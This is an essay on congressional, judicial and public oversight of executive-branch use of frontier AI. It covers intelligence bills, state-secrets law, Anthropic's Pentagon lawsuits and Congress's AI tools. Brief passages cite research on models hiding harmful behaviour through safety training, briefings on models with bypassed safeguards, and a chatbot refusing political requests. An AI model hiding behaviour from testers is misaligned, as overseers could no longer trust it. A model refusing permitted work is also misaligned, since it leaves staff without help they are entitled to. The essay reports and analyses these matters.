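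A frontier model would make Rockefeller's difficulty worse. A lawyer could have told him a good deal about warrants from a one-page description, but nobody can tell from a page whether a model's safeguards work or whether a test that found no dangerous ability was thorough.

### The CIA's search of Senate computers

Committee staff who get access may have to use it on the agency's premises. Starting in 2009, Senate Intelligence Committee investigators studied the CIA's past detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The agency insisted that they read its documents, more than six million pages, at a CIA site in Virginia, where it built a computer network with a section reserved for the committee.

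In March 2014 Dianne Feinstein, who then chaired the committee, told the Senate that the CIA had searched that section. The agency wanted to know how her staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported the committee's criticisms. The CIA's director, John Brennan, denied any hacking. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly entered the committee's part of the network and that agency staff had read some of the investigators' emails. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department opened no criminal case, and a review board he appointed recommended no punishment.

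If committee staff tested an AI model on the NSA's computers, the logs the agency keeps to protect against misuse by analysts would also record every question the staff asked. An official who read those logs would learn which programmes the committee suspected and how much it had worked out. A committee can avoid this only by using a system whose records the agency cannot read.

### The briefings of 2026

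Congress learned about the new models in 2026 largely from the companies that built them. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that in April the two companies separately gave House Homeland Security Committee staff classified briefings on their models capable of hacking. OpenAI said it had held several briefings with House and Senate committees that week. Members attended a different session, on models whose safeguards had been bypassed, and saw how such a model could help plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the panel's cyber subcommittee, said afterwards that Congress was "light years behind".

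On 13 May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the committee. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* reports that an aide who attended called it one of the first live demonstrations given to Congress. CyberScoop found that the committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, had missed it, as had Ogles and the senior Democrat on his subcommittee. Committee Democrats were also asking for a classified briefing, so the demonstration evidently did not answer all their questions.

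This committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA. It has no right under section 3091 to be kept informed about the NSA, and a private company could not be expected to provide that information. Members asked which agencies were using Mythos, but neither of the attendees who spoke to reporters described an answer.

The intelligence committees had a better source. Government Executive reported that Mark Warner, then the Senate committee's senior Democrat, told Politico that he and Cotton had heard about Mythos from General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA and Cyber Command. Warner gave no details. The committee's fifteen other senators may also have been briefed, since most of its work is secret and such briefings might not be made public. If they were not, the two leaders were in something like Rockefeller's position, though nobody has reported that Rudd barred them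 from consulting staff.

### The intelligence bills for fiscal 2027

Every year the two committees write a bill that authorises the spy agencies' spending and sets rules for them. The 2027 versions focus more on AI.

The most relevant provision is section 705 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It would require the Director of National Intelligence to report on any "novel use" of AI that an agency is considering for the coming year. A use counts as novel if it meets any one of these conditions:

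- the capability is missing from the agency's existing inventory of AI uses
- the use would break a restriction in that inventory
- executive-branch policy classes the use as "high-impact"

Each report would describe the proposed application, its risks and advantages, the precautions, the tests already done and those still needed, and any extra cost. The first would be due 90 days after the bill became law and the rest every 180 days. All would be classified, and the requirement would end in October 2032.

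The provision came from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. In his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, he argues that Congress should understand how agencies use AI and build in safeguards "before problems arise".

Section 705 would remove much of the agencies' discretion over what is "significant", because each new inventory entry would trigger a report whether or not anyone thought it important. That would improve oversight of analysis and hacking, but it would not cover domestic advice inside the White House, which is not an intelligence agency.

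Congress can also learn of changes late. The NSA reportedly took two months to move towards offensive uses of Mythos, and Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5 by five months. Either period would fit between two reports. An agency is supposed to list the uses it expects in the next year, but it can't list uses that people think of only after a new model arrives. If a stronger model took over a job already in the inventory, the agency could claim that nothing novel had happened. The executive can also change its own definition of "high-impact".

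Other parts of the Senate bill would produce records that an investigator could use. Section 703 would only require the intelligence director to consider rules for logging what AI agents do with intelligence and for tracing each action to a cleared person. Section 702 would order a review of the use of AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes. The resulting report would have to list the tools, how autonomous they are and whether a person checks the results. Under Section 710, the NSA's director would assess whether the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose can handle AI.

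Section 704 would let outside researchers test unreleased models in a secure facility run by the NSA's AI security centre, if the developers agreed. Other federal agencies could pay to use the facility. The section does not mention congressional staff.

Section 701 sets up a programme for warning AI companies about foreign threats, and bars the NSA from excluding a company over its political views or favouring one competitor over another. The June executive order has no such rule for choosing trusted partners.

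The House Intelligence Committee's bill focuses more on supplying the agencies. The committee says it would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber work, create a chief AI officer for the spy agencies and expand the role of the NSA's AI security centre. It would also forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the committees, and give the intelligence agencies' inspector general law-enforcement powers. Federal News Network noted that the unclassified text gives no figure for the AI funding, so most of Congress and the public cannot tell how much access the agencies would be buying.

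### Two senators who could not get a vote

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill on 20 May by 14 votes to 3. Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, two of the three Democrats who voted no, explained their votes in the committee's report. Wyden had filed two amendments to the classified annex, both about secret activities that troubled him. Cotton ruled that they had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld him by 9 votes to 8 on party lines. Wyden wrote that he had submitted them five days before the meeting, and that in more than 25 years as a member he could not recall the committee refusing even to consider such an amendment.

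Nothing public connects these activities with AI. The episode matters here because Wyden and Heinrich could not get a debate even in a closed room, although they evidently knew what the agencies were doing and had cleared staff and seats on the right committee. The rules also prevented them from telling anyone outside that room what the argument was about. Better notice would not have helped them, because they were one vote short.

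Wyden also objects that the bill would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Those lawyers advise on which activities are legal and would presumably have a say in what counts as significant. He welcomes a provision that would give agency whistleblowers guidance within seven days on how to approach the committees securely.

### What happens to the bills

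Neither bill had become law when the Senate report came out in August. The committees usually negotiate a single text afterwards. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* records how they did so for 2026, and it too has a classified annex.

The agreed intelligence bill often passes as part of the annual defence bill, as it did for fiscal 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes the defence bill as setting policy for most defence activities. The fiscal 2027 version was apparently still under negotiation in late November, when Democratic leaders were pressing to add export-control language. If Congress does not finish before the new members arrive on 3 January 2027, both intelligence bills lapse and the new committees must start again.

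### New chairs in January

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026).

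Jim Himes is likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Top Intel Dem Unsure if Alice Huang Is a Chinese Spy* (2026). The Speaker chooses the chair. Warner won re-election and is the natural candidate to chair the Senate committee, but the leadership list of 3 December did not include committee chairs.

The new chairs will be able to call hearings, hire staff and demand documents. Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains that most House chairs can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, on their own authority. Most Senate committees need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. With a majority on the Senate Intelligence Committee, Democrats could also give Wyden the debate he was refused.

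Passing new reporting laws will be harder. Trump has vowed to veto Democratic bills, according to Talking Points Memo's *DEMOCRATS TAKE BACK CONGRESS* (2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take about 32 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The committees may therefore have more success using section 3092, which already entitles them to request information.

How much the intelligence committees will ask about AI is uncertain. Democrats are preparing investigations into Trump's treatment of the spy agencies, and Himes told Reuters there was evidence of analysts being "hesitant to write on topics that they think might be controversial", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. The tracker of planned inquiries in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson,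 2026) includes a promise by Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, to investigate Nvidia and Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. That investigation could bring out documents about the June export controls on Anthropic, if the investigators look beyond chips. Himes has strongly supported early access for the NSA, and most Democrats on the Senate committee voted for its bill in May, so neither committee is likely to try to take models away from the agencies.

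Turnover is another problem. House rules limit ordinary members of the intelligence committee, but not its chair, to eight years in any twelve (The Washington Times, 2025). Members who spend several years learning how the NSA uses AI will then have to leave the committee.

### Whether a briefing is enough

Briefings can change members' minds. After the April session on bypassed safeguards, Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails. But whoever gives a demonstration chooses the task. Anthropic could show members that Mythos finds software flaws, but they could not learn from this which flaws the NSA had found or whether the agency had reported them for repair.

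Senators could arguably oversee AI as they oversee submarines, without operating it themselves, by relying on inspectors, test results and witnesses under oath. This works quite well for learning what a model can do. Staff don't even need Mythos 5 for much of this, since a committee could pay for Fable 5, its more restricted counterpart, like any other customer. A month of serious use would probably teach an aide more than a dozen briefings would.

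A committee needs hands-on access to the agency's own version of a model to check claims about it. Suppose the NSA tells the committee that its version refuses to assemble profiles of Americans from purchased data. An aide with access to that version could test this in an afternoon using invented records. With only a briefing, the aide would have to trust the agency or ask the developer, which may not want to embarrass a customer.

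A committee with its own copy of the model would still need the agency's logs, which section 3092 entitles it to request for any model used in intelligence work. It would also need cleared people who can understand the logs, and the chair would need permission to share the logs with them. If General Rudd told Warner and Cotton everything but they could not discuss it with an engineer, they would know more than Rockefeller did but could judge it little better.

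## What the courts can examine

A judge can order the NSA to stop doing something, which no congressional committee can do on its own. But courts act only when someone brings a case. That person must prove an injury and then answer the government's national security arguments, both of which are much harder when the facts are secret.

Suppose a lawyer with clients in Pakistan suspects that the NSA is using an unreleased model to search purchased records and build profiles of people like her. She thinks this is illegal and sues.

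### Proving an injury that nobody will confirm

A person who sues the government must first show standing, meaning that its conduct has harmed her or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that let the NSA collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They expected the NSA to pick up their calls to clients and sources abroad, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue. A future harm had to be "certainly impending", and their claim rested on guesses about whom the government would target and under which law. The cost of the flights didn't count, because the plaintiffs had chosen to spend the money to avoid a harm they couldn't prove.

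The lawyer in the example would have to rely on at least as much guesswork. She would have to show that the NSA has the model, that it ran the model on purchased records, that hers were among them, and that the result hurt her. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) makes the last part harder. A credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists, and the Supreme Court held that they could not claim damages for the false flag if the agency had never sent their files to anyone. By that reasoning, a false profile in an NSA database may not count as an injury until an official acts on it.

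The majority in *Clapper* said the surveillance could still be challenged, since the government must tell criminal defendants when it uses the resulting evidence. The Justice Department had not been telling defendants when the surveillance had only supplied leads, and it changed this practice later that year. A leak helped plaintiffs more than this requirement did. After The Guardian published a secret order to Verizon that Edward Snowden had leaked, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that the NSA was collecting its phone records. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

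### The accident report in the Reynolds case

If the lawyer establishes standing, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine men. Three of them were civilian engineers, whose widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report.

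Under *Reynolds*, the head of a department must claim the privilege personally, and the judge must find a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The judge should not insist on seeing a document if the circumstances already show that danger. Once the judge accepts the claim, the plaintiff cannot use the evidence, even if they badly need it.

In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report online. It showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires, and it contained no explanation of how the secret equipment worked. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005. The court thought the Air Force might have meant that details of the bomber itself were secret, so the families had not proved that the Air Force lied.

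An NSA log would be harder to judge than the accident report. One line might show that an analyst had profiled a senator, and the next might name a real foreign target. The government's claim would then be partly true, and a judge would have to decide whether the two could be separated.

Two Supreme Court rulings from March 2022 strengthened the privilege. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner at Guantánamo wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The prison's location had been public knowledge for years, but the Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm it. News reports that the NSA uses Mythos would therefore not stop the government from claiming that the details are secret.

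In *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslims in California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. They argued that a law letting judges examine surveillance records in private replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, though it did not decide whether the privilege applied to their evidence. If Congress wants judges to review AI logs in private, it would be wise to state in the law that the privilege cannot prevent this.

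### Deference on security judgments

Judges also tend to accept officials' predictions about security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. The Court said that predicting who might leak secrets is up to the executive, unless Congress provides otherwise.

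*Egan* was about one man's security clearance, but government lawyers cite it much more widely. They would probably cite it if a developer challenged the NSA's decision that its model was too dangerous to release, or if a company challenged its exclusion from the list of trusted partners. The June order creates no enforceable rights, so either company would have to rely on a statute or the Constitution. Constitutional claims do better than statutory ones, and within months of *Egan* the Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue his constitutional claims in *Webster v. Doe*.

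### Criminal cases and hidden leads

Secrecy costs the government more in a criminal trial, because it may have to drop the charges. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out the steps:

1. Prosecutors can ask the judge, in private, to let them withhold classified material from the defence or replace it with a summary.
2. The defendant must give notice of any secrets he plans to reveal at trial.
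3. The judge holds a hearing, usually closed, on which secrets are relevant and whether a substitute would give the defendant substantially the same ability to defend himself.
4. If no substitute is good enough and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges.

This works only for secrets that prosecutors bring to the judge. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intelligence intercepts and other secret sources, and told agents to hide the tips' origin. Agents might learn that a certain truck would be at a certain stop, and police would find some other reason to search it. A frontier model could produce many such tips from purchased data. The defence would see an ordinary traffic stop and have no reason to ask about a model. The prosecutor might not know about the model either.

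A defendant who knew about the model's role could ask whether the search was legal, how often the model was wrong and whether it had ranked someone else as a likelier suspect. Federal surveillance law requires notice when evidence derives from electronic surveillance, but it doesn't mention leads that a model finds in purchased records.

O'Keefe describes a system that combines data from many agencies, spots possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to prosecute opponents while ignoring its allies. Each charge might be sound, and he notes that a selective prosecution defence is hard to win. Since *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants have had to show that the government did not prosecute similar people before they can demand its files. The best proof here would be the model's list of uncharged allies, which would be in those files.

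### Anthropic's injunction

Anthropic's lawsuit in California is the strongest evidence that courts can restrain the executive over AI. The company sued on 9 March 2026, after it refused to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. It challenged President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using its products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with it, and its formal labelling as a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists five claims. Anthropic alleged that the government retaliated against it for protected speech, that it was denied due process, and that the president exceeded his powers. It brought the other two claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned.

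On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. She found that Anthropic would probably win its speech and due process claims. According to Breaking Defense (2026), she wrote that the official reasons for the label appeared "pretextual" and the real motive appeared to be "unlawful retaliation". Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

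The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the government from enforcing any of the three acts. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers by lawful means. Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency stay. The government appealed but did not seek a stay.

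The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second law, from 2018, which Anthropic challenged separately in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The later rulings, drawn from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its page on the California case and Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026), were:

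| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the exclusion, but speeds up the case |
| Late April | District court, California | Refuses to pause its own case |
| 27 April | Ninth Circuit | Puts the government's appeal against the injunction on hold |
| 27 August | District court, California | Final judgment for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the exclusion, 2–1 |

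### Two courts, two levels of deference

By August, Lin had the government's full justification, a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's main fear, that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. The government then relied on its lack of trust in Anthropic, citing the company's criticism in the press.

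Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on security, but she concluded that its conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The label contradicted Hegseth's earlier threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude. The day after he formally applied it, one of his officials emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Agencies were also discussing Mythos with Anthropic.

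She also found that Hegseth had not told congressional committees, as required, which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. His six identical letters didn't discuss any. She ruled for the government on only a few claims, including one that Trump had exceeded his powers.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might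 design Claude to refuse some military tasks, according to Huamani. The court also rejected the speech and due process claims that Lin had accepted.

The majority has a technical point. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models with hidden harmful behaviour that survived standard safety training, so a supplier might be able to hide something from the Pentagon's testers. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But as Lin pointed out, this is true of every AI company's models. That is a good reason to test all suppliers more rigorously, but a poor reason to single out the one that criticised the government. If judges defer to the executive because AI is opaque, the executive will win more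 often as it uses more AI.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its non-military business with those contractors, unless the Ninth Circuit overturns it.

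### Why Anthropic could sue

Anthropic had none of the difficulties that the lawyer in the example would face. Trump announced his order on Truth Social and Hegseth announced his on X, so the company knew what the government had done and to whom. The posts were also evidence of motive. Anthropic's injury was easy to prove because more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the label, and it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue. The government put its whole record on the public docket, so no dispute over secret evidence delayed the California case.

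An official who said less in public could have done much of the same damage. Lin noted that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce Hegseth's ban by quietly declining to renew their contracts. Contractors that lost work this way, and Anthropic itself, might never learn why.

The case also concerned how the government treated a supplier, not what officials did with the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts and has no direct view of how the department uses Claude. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was only a contract term. If an analyst had broken it, Anthropic, the company most able and most motivated to sue, would not have known.

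### When one side has better AI

Judges also need time and skilled help, and a federal trial judge usually has only two or three law clerks. Government lawyers with a model that nobody else had could raise more arguments, answer objections faster and search millions of documents for the few that helped them. Opposing lawyers and the judge's clerks would have to check that work with weaker tools.

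The problem would be worst in secret proceedings. When prosecutors privately ask a judge for permission to withhold classified material from the defense, no opposing lawyer is there to find weak points in the request. The judge also can't paste a classified brief into a commercial AI service. The judge would have to work without AI or use a system approved for classified material, which the executive would probably control.

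There is little direct evidence about any of this. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with or without AI. OpenAI's o1-preview raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks and improved the quality of the work, though the model also made some things up. The experiment suggests that AI would give lawyers a large advantage over those without it, but it does not show that a model one month newer would matter. No public evidence shows that government lawyers have used an unreleased model in a case.

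Courts have some access to AI. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the executive's purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer the government version of Claude to all three branches. On the day of Trump's order, the agency suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. A court that relied on the agency for AI could lose a model because of a presidential order, perhaps while hearing a case about that order. Access alone would not be enough, since in 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings containing errors after their staff had used public AI tools to draft them.

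Better AI would not have saved the government's case before Lin, because judges generally assess the reasons an agency had when it acted, not better ones its lawyers think of later. But before the agency acted, a good model could have helped by giving Hegseth, within minutes, a plausible written account of milder measures and their faults. Courts often treat a thorough record as a sign that officials thought carefully, and AI makes such a record very easy to produce.

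### Proposals for judicial review

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict dangerous models. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. These conditions would cover open-weight models and apply whatever legal authority the president used. The Center cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these problems.

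Covering every legal authority matters because the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. So to challenge the removal, Anthropic could not have used one of its most successful arguments against the Pentagon, and would have had to rely mainly on the Constitution.

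Some supporters of the government also accept a role for judges. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he thought Lin had undervalued the military's need for suppliers that cannot veto lawful operations.

Delay would still be a problem. Lin acted quickly, but her injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued and took effect a week later. The June export controls lasted 18 days. A developer could win in court only after most of a short restriction had passed, unless the law required a first ruling within a few days.

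Reviewing restrictions on models would also not help the lawyer in the example, who objects to how an agency uses a model. O'Keefe's plan for congressional approval comes closer to helping, because officials who knowingly deployed AI in a protected area without approval would face civil and criminal penalties. A judge could enforce that rule without second-guessing a security prediction, but someone would still have to discover the breach. The State Secrets Protection Act, which members of Congress first introduced in 2008, would have required judges to examine the evidence themselves before accepting a claim of privilege.

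Requiring prosecutors to tell criminal defendants when a model supplied a lead might achieve more than any of these. Defendants already have standing and a right to a lawyer, and the government has to weigh keeping its secrets against losing the case. Intelligence agencies would have to label every tip that came from a model so that prosecutors knew what to disclose.

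## The AI available to legislators, opposition parties and the public

Legislators, rival parties and reporters can question the executive's work more closely if their AI is about as good as the executive's. Nearly all of them use commercial products. Some congressional offices use these well, but others have barely started, often for reasons unrelated to the executive.

### Approved tools in the House and Senate

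The House and Senate approve software separately. The House's chief administrative officer has conditionally approved Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Anthropic's Claude Pro, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). In March 2026 the Senate's administrators cleared Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with official Senate data. They offered every employee Copilot and one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, according to the memo printed in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*.

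The memo doesn't mention Claude or explain its absence. WDBO's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* noted that Anthropic was then in dispute with the Trump administration, but the president's order to stop using Claude did not bind the Senate, and nobody has confirmed that the dispute led to the omission. Claude was still missing from the Senate's list in August, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post story, listed it for the House only. Neither chamber publishes its list, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, so a later change could easily go unnoticed. The omission probably makes little difference to senators, since OpenAI's best model roughly matches Anthropic's.

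In 2025 the House bought up to 6,000 one-year Copilot licences, its biggest purchase. It had banned staff from using Copilot the year before because it feared leaks. A hearing record from the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation (2026) shows that 150 members' offices had licences before the House opened the scheme to every office in January. By August staff were using roughly half the licences, and the House had extended the deal.

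Copilot refuses political requests, an odd limitation for a tool used in a legislature. In one reply that a staffer shared with the Post's reporters, it declined to criticise any party, politician or political group. This wouldn't affect an aide analysing a budget, but oversight often means criticising named officials, so an aide who wanted a fierce letter to a Cabinet secretary might have to switch to ChatGPT or Claude. The reporters described only one refusal, which doesn't show how far the restriction extends.

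In June the House's AI Center also gave all staff a secure chatbot, which the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) calls the chamber's first premium AI service for the whole institution. Congress has been slower to adopt agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. In the spring, the newsletter Keeping Pace reported that neither chamber had formally approved them for internal use. In July Representative Stephanie Bice requested money for "Mia", an agent connected to House data, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee still had to approve the request.

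AI agents matter for oversight because an agency may answer a request with 50,000 pages, which an agent can work through overnight. By contrast, Copilot has access only to what a user puts into a prompt, according to the Senate's memo.

Aubrey Wilson trains congressional staff for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit led by former staffers. She told House appropriators that approving a new tool often takes over a year because minor updates go through the same security review as risky new products (Wilson, 2026, *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). In June she told Tews that many staffers had never written a prompt and that some members had banned AI from their offices (Tews, 2026, *Can Congress Use AI?*).

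Some offices use AI more than official approvals suggest. A former senior House staffer told the Post that his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude was a "free-for-all". One Republican aide loaded years of contacts and text messages into his personal Claude account and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. An aide like that may be better equipped than many civil servants, though he may also be breaking rules without knowing it.

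### The Library of Congress and its $5.4 million

Members also rely on the Congressional Research Service, the part of the Library of Congress that answers their questions and summarises bills. The Library asked for $5.4 million in fiscal 2027 for its own AI platform, where it could develop models using confidential congressional data. The acting Librarian, Robert Newlen, said in March that without one "we will be left behind, as will Congress" (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says*, 2026).

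The research service tested AI on its backlog of bill summaries, and fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, FedScoop (2026) reported in June. Its director, Karen Donfried, asked for another $1.6 million a year to pay for more specialised models and five technical staff.

Wilson thinks the standards are part of the problem. Newlen had said the service could not accept a single bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard, so an expensive platform would go unused. She also expects commercial models to overtake anything Congress commissions through a multi-year contract. She is probably right about custom models, but her criticism does not refute the confidentiality argument, because a platform that Congress controls could run commercial models and still keep members' questions from the executive.

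The House's 2027 spending bill would give the Library $875 million, $23 million more than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. It is unclear from that total whether it includes money for the AI platform.

### What became of the $1 deals

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. Anthropic also meant its offer to reach Congress and the judiciary "pending their approval", according to Quartz's *ChatGPT and Claude are entering the U.S. government. Should we be concerned?*. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that, a month later, the House Speaker's office said the $1 offers applied to Congress and that it was discussing the same price with Microsoft.

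The deals seem to have done little for either branch. The House approved Claude but the Senate did not, and FedScoop could not establish whether the discounts covered the Senate's licences. House offices kept buying their own subscriptions. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* found that they spent $112,442 on ChatGPT and $13,396 on Claude between January 2025 and March 2026, so it is unlikely that everyone had a $1 licence. There is no public sign that any court took up Anthropic's one-year offer, and Trump's order against the company came about halfway through that year.

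### Tools and budgets in the executive

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan required agencies to give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit. Agencies had already listed 2,133 uses of AI that January, 241 of them at the Justice Department. People familiar with the House's operations told the Post that the House adopted AI so quickly partly to keep pace with the executive. One of them said that if Congress fell behind, "then we're not performing effective oversight."

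Congress has a much smaller budget for AI than the security agencies do. POPVOX found $156,693 of identifiable AI spending in House records for those 15 months, including $33,902 by committees. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic gave up was worth $200 million. The White House approved $9 billion for the spy agencies to catch up on AI, nearly 1,700 times what the Library asked for.

These comparisons exaggerate the gap. POPVOX's figure leaves out the centrally bought Copilot licences, the agencies have far more employees than Congress, and the $9 billion has to pay for data centres. A committee of 50 people could give everyone an excellent commercial subscription for less than one employee's salary. Money limits Congress more when it wants to run thousands of agents at once, or to install a model on a classified network. Staff may not paste classified material into the approved chatbots,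 so they can't use them to examine secret logs.

### A party has no right to classified tools

Under American law, a political party is a private association. No statute entitles the Democratic or Republican National Committee to see classified information, let alone use a classified model. A politician's access depends on the office he or she holds and doesn't extend to the party.

Opposition members of Congress have the strongest position. They sit on the intelligence committees and hold half the seats in the Gang of Eight. A 1928 law also lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from agencies without the chair's support. The law is hard to enforce. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue under it, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case. None of these rights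 lets members use a model. Members may not spend official resources on campaigns, so a party can't lawfully borrow a congressional office's AI.

Presidential nominees receive intelligence briefings under a custom that Harry Truman began in 1952, though no law requires it. The briefings usually survey threats around the world and leave out covert operations. In August 2024 Trump said he would decline his because he expected officials to accuse him of leaking. A nominee might learn from a briefing that the NSA has a powerful new model, but could not tell campaign researchers about it or let them use the model. Candidates for Congress get no such briefings, so the custom did not help the opposition in the 2026 midterms.

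A winning candidate gets more, including offices and money under the Presidential Transition Act. Since 2004, federal law has also entitled the president-elect to a classified summary of major threats and covert operations soon after the election. The outgoing administration can be slow to provide this help. In 2020 the official who had to release transition help to Joe Biden waited until 23 November, and Biden received his first daily intelligence brief a week later. Congress changed the rules in 2022 so that both sides get help if nobody concedes within five days. Transition access would help a new president discover how the last one had used a model, but it begins after the vote, too late to help anyone defeat the president who was using it.

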